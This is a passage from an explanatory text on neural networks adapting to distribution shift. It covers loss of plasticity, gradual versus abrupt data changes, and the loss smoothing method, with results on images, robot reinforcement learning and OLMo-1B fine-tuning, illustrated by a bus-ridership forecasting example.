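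In their fitted formula, doubling the number of weights delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, it predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, which extrapolates to more than three times the largest size they tested. The effect was small, and differences between the languages often hid it. They reset the optimiser at the start of each language, so its state was not the cause. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity on a constant mixture of all eight languages, without any shift.

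Liu and Mou (2026) found in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that it also matters how abruptly the data change. They trained a network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. After 50 such changes, its accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to chance. When they moved from the old labels to the new in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Mixing old and new examples in gradually changing proportions also worked well, especially on text. They prove that training can follow a slowly moving solution, but the proof assumes that each small change only slightly stretches or rotates the error landscape, and new random labels may not meet that assumption.

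A forecaster whose network has been through two or three shifts probably doesn't need to worry about it losing plasticity. The experiments with gradual change are more useful to her, because they suggest she can soften a sudden shift by choosing which data to train on.

### Loss smoothing

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, propose a general method for this. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces the old training objective with the new one at once. Loss smoothing trains on a mixture of the two:

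J = (1 − α) · J_old + α · J_new, with α = min(k/τ, 1)

J_old is the average error on the old task, J_new is the average error on the new one, k is the number of training steps since the switch, and τ is the length of the transition in steps. With τ = 500, the new task has a fifth of the weight after 100 steps and full weight from step 500 on.

When k is small, the network still fits the old task, so J_old has almost no gradient and the new data move the weights in small steps. As the weights move, J_old penalizes changes that would damage the old predictions but leaves the network free to change in ways the old task doesn't depend on.

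The forecaster needs old data to compute J_old. For a series of image tasks, Patil and colleagues stored one batch of 256 old examples, and storing more did not help further. For language models, they used a sample of 500 million tokens from the original training text. For agents that learn from rewards, they kept earlier experience along with the agent's training targets from that time.

In the small bus network, suppose the metro halves the share of office workers who take the bus, but students still ride as before. Training on the holiday data alone would lower the forecast to 0.71 passengers per student. With loss smoothing, the stored term-time days keep the student forecast at 1, because the weight on students rises as the head falls. If the transition is slow enough, the forecasts end up right for both groups. But if students had also switched to the metro, the correct figure would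 be 0.5, and smoothing would leave the forecast further off than ordinary fine-tuning would. Loss smoothing helps when the old data are still accurate for cases the new data don't cover.

### Results on images

Patil and colleagues trained a small network on 100 versions of CIFAR-10 in turn, for 20,000 steps each. In one series, each version scrambled the pixels differently, and in the other, each reassigned the labels. Loss smoothing gave higher accuracy than an abrupt switch on both training and unseen images, and the advantage grew over the series. With scrambled pixels, though, slowly raising the learning rate after each switch worked about as well, so the smaller early steps may explain most of the gain. Slowly raising the learning rate had little effect with reassigned labels.

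Replacing the stored examples with EWC's penalty on changes to important weights was much less effective. EWC estimates importance at the old weights, and Patil and colleagues suspect that this estimate is out of date after a few steps.

They also adapted a Transformer trained on ImageNet to six collections of images in other styles, such as paintings and sketches. The table gives the typical accuracy on the new style and on the original ImageNet images. Constant replay gives the old and new tasks equal weight throughout training.

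| Training | New style | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | 75.9% | 14.0% |
| Constant replay | 76.2% | 83.9% |
| Smoothing over 10% of training | 76.2% | 68.3% |
| Smoothing over all of training | 76.4% | 83.9% |

Smoothing preserved nearly all of the network's ability on the old images but raised accuracy on the new ones by only half a percentage point, so it is useful mainly if the old images may return. The longest transition worked best here, but on the versions of CIFAR-10 a transition lasting all of training did much worse than a short one. This is probably because the ImageNet labels don't contradict the new ones, since the network had a separate head for each set of labels. When the labels of the same images change, every old example is misleading.

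### Results with rewards and language models

The gains were larger in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Patil and colleagues first trained simulated robots on recorded data and then let them practise for 500,000 steps. In the scores below, 100 is roughly expert level. OPT is a competing method for moving from recorded data to practice.

| Tasks | No recorded data | Abrupt switch | OPT | Loss smoothing |
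|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | 53.2 | 70.2 | 51.7 | 73.7 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 0.0 | 46.4 | 69.3 | 83.3 |
| Handling objects | 65.1 | 58.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| Average | 39.4 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 77.6 |

Loss smoothing beat the abrupt switch on ten of the 14 tasks, tied on two and did worse on two. On a walking task with poor recorded data, it scored 68.0 against the abrupt switch's 74.7, a difference within the noise between runs. No method learned to move a ball to a target. Patil and colleagues chose the transition length for each group of tasks using the same benchmark results, which somewhat favours their method.

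They then tried smoothing in agents that had no recorded data and whose situation changed continuously as they learned. It improved performance on 5 of 6 tasks with one algorithm and 15 of 18 with another. Because these agents had no clear moment of shift, the researchers treated a shift as occurring at a fixed interval of steps and tuned that interval as well. They describe the results as exploratory.

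Patil and colleagues fine-tuned seven versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on two collections of example conversations. The versions had been saved after between 1.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. Earlier research had found that longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. With the abrupt switch, results again got worse with longer pretraining, but with smoothing they held steady or improved. On one of the collections, the version with the most pretraining did best.

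Constant replay of the original text also reduced the decline, so for language models the experiment supports keeping some old data in the mixture but gives less reason to prefer a gradual transition. The fine-tuning sets contained 160,800 and 200,000 examples, and the image experiments also had plenty of new data. None of the experiments tested a network with only a few new observations.

### How long the transition should last

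Loss smoothing protects old features from early damage, but the model takes longer to learn the new task. This delay is a problem for a forecaster, because her model has to make predictions during the transition. Most of Patil and colleagues' scores don't reflect the delay, since they measure performance at the end of training.

If the model for the late-evening bus is a single average and the objective is squared error, minimising the mixture gives a forecast of (1 − α) times the old average plus α times the new one. Suppose that loss smoothing increases α linearly with the number of new counts until it reaches 1 after τ days. The table gives the total excess error over the first sixteen forecasts for two sizes of jump.

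| Length of transition | Jump of 5 passengers | Jump of 20 passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 357 | 732 |
| 4 days | 233 | 936 |
| 12 days | 189 | 1,881 |
| 32 days | 255 | 3,896 |

After the small jump, the best transition lasts twelve days, and its total is close to the best blend's 171. After the large jump, the forecaster should switch as soon as she has one count. When the shift is large, making the transition too long is a much worse mistake than making it too short.

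The best length for a network's transition also varies widely. On the versions of CIFAR-10, it was 500 of the 20,000 steps for scrambled pixels and 5,000 for reassigned labels. For the robots, it was 50,000 of 500,000 steps on most tasks but 250,000 in the mazes. An agent in a maze gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, so its new experience contains little information at first and it needs the recorded data for longer.

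Patil and colleagues found these lengths by trying several, which a forecaster can't do with a few days of new data. She can tune the length on an earlier shift, as Doumèche and colleagues did with the first lockdown when they chose how fast their electricity model should adapt. Without an earlier shift, she can train copies of the network with different transition lengths and compare their errors on each day's new observations before training on them. This takes more computing, and the comparison is unreliable in the first days. But a long transition does the most harm after a large shift, which shows up quickly in the errors, so a copy with a short transition would soon have lower errors than the others.
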